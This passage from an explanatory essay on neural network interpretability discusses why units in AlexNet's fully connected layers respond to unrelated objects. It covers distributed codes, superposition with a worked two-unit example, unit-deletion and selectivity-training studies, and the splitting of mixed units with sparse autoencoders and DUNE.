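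Agrawal and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 channels, ranked the channels by the size of their weights, and retrained on only the highest-ranked ones. For the person class, one channel gave half the full performance. Reaching 90% of full performance took 15 channels for people, 20 for cats, 40 for aeroplanes and 100 for cows. The researchers call 30 to 40 typical, though nine of the 20 classes needed 45 or more.

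So most classes depend on many channels, but we can't infer from this whether each channel serves many classes. Agrawal and colleagues listed the 50 most useful channels for each class and found little overlap between the lists, except for related classes. But this test could not have shown that each channel serves a single class, because the 20 lists have 1,000 places in total, so the average channel has to appear on about four of them. Even with the channels spread as evenly as possible, two lists would share 15% of their channels on average, compared with 19.5% for random lists.

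Agrawal and colleagues also found that about 16% of fc6 units and 22% of fc7 units are active for a typical image. If the same holds for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of similar size, the average fc6 unit must be active for photographs from at least 160 classes. When they replaced every positive activation with 1, a classifier's score on PASCAL photographs fell only from 71.7 to 71.5 out of 100 for fc6 and from 74.1 to 73.7 for fc7. Nearly all the information about objects is therefore in which units are active, not how strongly. A unit's weak response to trucks can matter as much to such a classifier as its strong response to turtles.

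Training assigns objects to units only in fc8, so a distributed code should appear in every hidden layer but not in fc8. This prediction fits the sudden disappearance of blends in fc8, but not the difference between conv5 and fc6.

Dropout might account for that difference, because AlexNet uses it only in fc6 and fc7. Dropout discourages the network from relying on any single unit to identify a class, so each unit may end up helping to identify many classes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites related work in which noise inside a network, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, produced mixed units even when the network had enough units. Dropout is a kind of noise, so it could plausibly explain AlexNet's mixed units, but this remains a conjecture.

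### More features than units

A layer can have mixed units even when it has enough units for each object to have its own. The rotated lamp and tree channels were both mixed, although two channels are enough for two objects. A feature here is any property of the input that is useful to the network, such as a curve or a dog's head. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so some features must share units.

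Suppose a layer has only two units for three objects. Let t, d and b be 1 if an image contains a turtle, a diver or a bell, and 0 if it does not. The two units could be

u₁ = max(0, t − d + b)

u₂ = max(0, d − t + b)

The next layer can then recover the objects as follows:

turtle = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

diver = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

bell = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

Both units are mixed, since one responds to turtles and bells and the other to divers and bells. The table compares the squared errors of this code with those of a layer that has one unit for turtles, one for divers and none for bells.

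| Objects present | u₁ | u₂ | Recovered turtle, diver, bell | Error, mixed units | Error, dedicated units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turtle | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diver | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bell | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turtle, diver | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Turtle, bell | 2 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diver, bell | 0 | 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
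| All three | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The mixed units make no mistakes as long as the image contains at most one object. If each object is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 4p² − 2p³ for the mixed units and p for the dedicated ones. Mixing therefore gives a lower error when p is below about 0.29. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.038 with mixed units and 0.1 with dedicated ones. At p = 0.5, it is 0.75 against 0.5, so the layer does better to ignore bells.

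The best code depends on how important each object is, as well as how rare it is. If errors about turtles counted only a tenth as much as errors about divers or bells, the layer could give divers and bells their own units and ignore turtles. The mixed code would then be better only if p were below about 0.05.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022) found much the same in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had five units for ten features of decreasing importance. When each feature was present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When each was present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit, and the next three shared the other two units in a code like the one above. When each was present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units.

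In a larger network that had to compute with its features, many units had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and the other features would show up only among weaker activations, as with the conv5 channel for dog faces and flowers. Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks.

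Superposition seems to predict more mixing in conv5 than in fc6, unless fc6 represents far more features. One reason is that conv5 has 256 channels at each position, while fc6 has 4,096 units. Another is that objects are rarer in the input to a conv5 unit, because a turtle is less likely to be at one particular position than somewhere in the photograph. The 2016 pictures suggest the opposite, with more mixing in fc6. In fc8, which has as many units as classes, superposition predicts no mixing.

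It also predicts that adding units should make mixing less common. If the code is distributed for another reason, such as dropout, adding units need not have that effect. Bau and his co-workers trained a wider AlexNet that had more detectors in conv5, but it also lacked the hidden fully connected layers.

### Networks that must hold several items

Jeffrey Bowers and his co-workers made a seemingly opposite claim in a 2014 paper, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*. They argued that a network that has to hold several items at once develops units that each respond to a single item, because the overlapping patterns of a distributed code would be ambiguous.

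The two claims conflict less than they seem to. In the table above, a turtle with a diver produces the same activations as an empty image, which is a superposition catastrophe. Mixed units cause little error only when such combinations are rare. When features often occur together, the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained also develop dedicated units.

AlexNet has to name only one object per photograph, so both accounts allow for mixed units. Photographs of scenes contain many objects, and the scene network did have more channels for whole objects than the ImageNet network, as expected under both accounts. But the generator's pictures for the scene network's fc6 and fc7 units still looked like blends. This is a weak test, since the scene network also gives only one label per photograph and doesn't have to keep the objects apart.

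### One feature that looks like several

A unit may respond to unrelated objects because they share a feature. Unit 22 of fc6, which responds to turtles, divers and bells, might be responding to a rounded outline. If so, the unit is not mixed and needs no special explanation, because it responds to a single feature.

Simple shapes and textures could make a unit respond to unrelated objects at any depth, and more abstract features could do the same in later layers. Nothing in this explanation is specific to fc6 and fc7, except perhaps that people find it harder to name what units in those layers respond to.

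We can test whether turtles and bells activate unit 22 because both are round by comparing the inputs through which they activate it. If roundness is the reason, they should share many of the same inputs from pool5, whereas in a mixed unit the inputs should differ. Hesse and colleagues used this idea to classify the clock-and-cauliflower channel in ResNet-50 as mixed.

### What happens when a unit is deleted?

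A unit could respond to trucks without the network using that response. Researchers have tried to measure how much units matter by deleting them (fixing their activations at zero) and checking how much worse the network does.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues deleted channels from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They found a correlation of −0.428 between a channel's class selectivity and the harm caused by deleting it, so less selective channels tended to be more important. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. This makes sense because an early channel that detects a common edge serves every class. Selective and unselective units were also about equally important in the networks they trained on handwritten digits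 and on ImageNet.

In a reply the same year, Zhou and others confirmed the results for single units but also deleted many units together. According to Leavitt and Morcos, those tests suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all. The results may differ because units are redundant. If six channels respond to lamps, deleting any one of them does little harm, but deleting all six might make lamps hard to recognise. The benefit seems modest, since *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the same result as only mildly favourable to selectivity.

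The effect of deleting a unit also depends on the kind of selectivity it has. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting units with a strong preference for edges of one orientation harmed the network more than deleting units with a weak preference.

Kanda and colleagues deleted single units in AlexNet's fc6 and fc7, the layers with units that respond to blends of unrelated objects, and measured the percentage change in the loss, which rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Deleting a unit raised the loss by a median of 0.053% in fc6 and 0.064% in fc7, so the typical unit helps a little. Deleting their example of a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, while deleting their example of an unselective unit raised it by 0.293%.

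| Layer | Correlation of harm with category index | Correlation of harm with sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

In fc6, then, units that respond to many classes tend to matter more, but this may be mostly because they are active more often. Sparseness, which measures only how rarely a unit responds, is the better predictor of harm in fc6 in both networks. A unit that is active for a quarter of the photographs can affect five times as many outputs as one that is active for a twentieth. The result does not extend to fc7, the other hidden fully connected layer, where the correlations are close to zero.

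Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 fc6 units in AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the total loss. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss for its preferred class and lowered it for the others. They conclude that selective units help their own class and slightly hurt the rest.

Half of that conclusion follows from how they chose the units. The other 999 classes supply 99.9% of the photographs, so if deleting a unit lowers the total loss, it almost has to lower the loss for those classes. The more informative half is that deletion hurt the preferred class, which means that even units that looked harmful overall helped with the class they preferred. But the 597 units are only about 29% of the more selective half of the layer, and for most of the others, deletion did not lower the total loss.

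When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective ones, the network did better with both kinds than with only selective or only unselective units. The negative correlation for single units is therefore no reason to remove all the selective ones.

None of these experiments separated mixed units from unmixed ones, so an unselective unit might respond to a dozen unrelated objects or to a single texture that a dozen classes share. The clock-and-cauliflower channel in ResNet-50 is better evidence that a network uses a mixture, because Hesse and colleagues considered only channels that contributed noticeably to the scores of both classes.

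### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting a unit shows whether a finished network depends on it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term for class selectivity to the quantity that training minimises. The term's sign determines whether training lowers or raises selectivity while the network learns to classify, and its size determines how strongly.

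*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that networks did not need class-selective units to perform well, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse. It adds that selectivity may be a misleading guide to how networks function.

That claim goes beyond what the experiment shows. A network that can work without selective units may still use them when ordinary training produces them, as Kanda and colleagues' results for preferred classes suggest. The finding does show that single units need not represent single classes, which is consistent with a distributed code.

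The stage of training may also matter. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training photographs, a period that Leavitt and Morcos had barely examined. They also describe a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which networks trained to be more selective coped better with adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors), while those trained to be less selective coped better with more natural distortions.

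### Splitting mixed units

If a unit mixes several features, it should be possible to separate them. A sparse autoencoder does this for a whole layer at once. It turns the layer's activations h into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = max(0, W₁(h − b₁))

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σz

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and researchers hope each direction represents one feature.

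The two-unit code above shows why the penalty helps. A bell produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could represent them as a turtle, (1, 0), plus a diver, (0, 1), with a total activation of 2. A bell feature that points along (1, 1) with length 1 needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. But the penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn one feature for two things that merely tend to occur together.

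Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early convolutional layers of InceptionV1. One unit was known to respond to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. With a larger λ, the activation of the double-curve feature shrank and those of the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the autoencoder caused the remaining mixture. Gorton checked images from the whole range of activations, not only the top ones, but presents these cases as examples and does not report how many units split cleanly.

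When Hesse and colleagues split the clock-and-cauliflower channel in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, both copies kept the shared inputs. To avoid counting these twice, the method subtracts a third copy that has only the shared inputs:

(clock + shared) + (cauliflower + shared) − shared = original

The network's output therefore stays the same. The synthetic picture for the original channel combined parts of digital clocks with patterns from cauliflowers. The pictures for the two copies showed clocks and cauliflowers separately, apart from faint traces of cauliflower in the clock picture. So at least one blended picture, from a convolutional layer, did reflect a real mixture in the channel.

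*DUNE* (2026) extends the idea to more than two concepts and needs no class labels. For each strong activation of a unit, it multiplies every input by its weight to find what that input contributed. It then groups activations with similar contributions and makes a subunit for each group. Suppose a unit responds to turtles through a shell channel, to divers through a goggles channel, and to both through a water channel. One subunit receives the shell weight, the other receives the goggles weight, and each receives half the water weight. The subunits' activations add up to the original sum.

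The main results are for the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The table compares DUNE with the original units and two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Coherence measures how similar a unit's top 100 images are to each other in the model's representation. Predictability is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activations and those predicted from a single concept.

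| Units or features | Coherence | Predictability | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE's subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE's subunits are much purer than the original units by these measures, but a correlation of 0.34 is still low, so one concept predicts only a small part of what a typical subunit does. The ranking of methods also depends on how the units are judged. When three vision-language models compared the top nine images of units from different methods, they chose an older method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, in 78% of comparisons and DUNE in 67%. But rebuilding the layer with the older method reduced accuracy to 78.3%.

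Top images can also be a poor guide to the new features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that top images work well only for features that respond to a particular place in the image, and some features in vision transformers do not.

These results cover early convolutional layers, a late convolutional layer and the end of a transformer, but not AlexNet's fc6 or fc7. DUNE works on any layer that computes weighted sums, so researchers could apply it to fc6. For unit 22, it would show whether turtles and trucks activate the unit through the same pool5 channels. Because fc6 has a separate weight for each position, it would also show whether they activate the unit through the same parts of the image.
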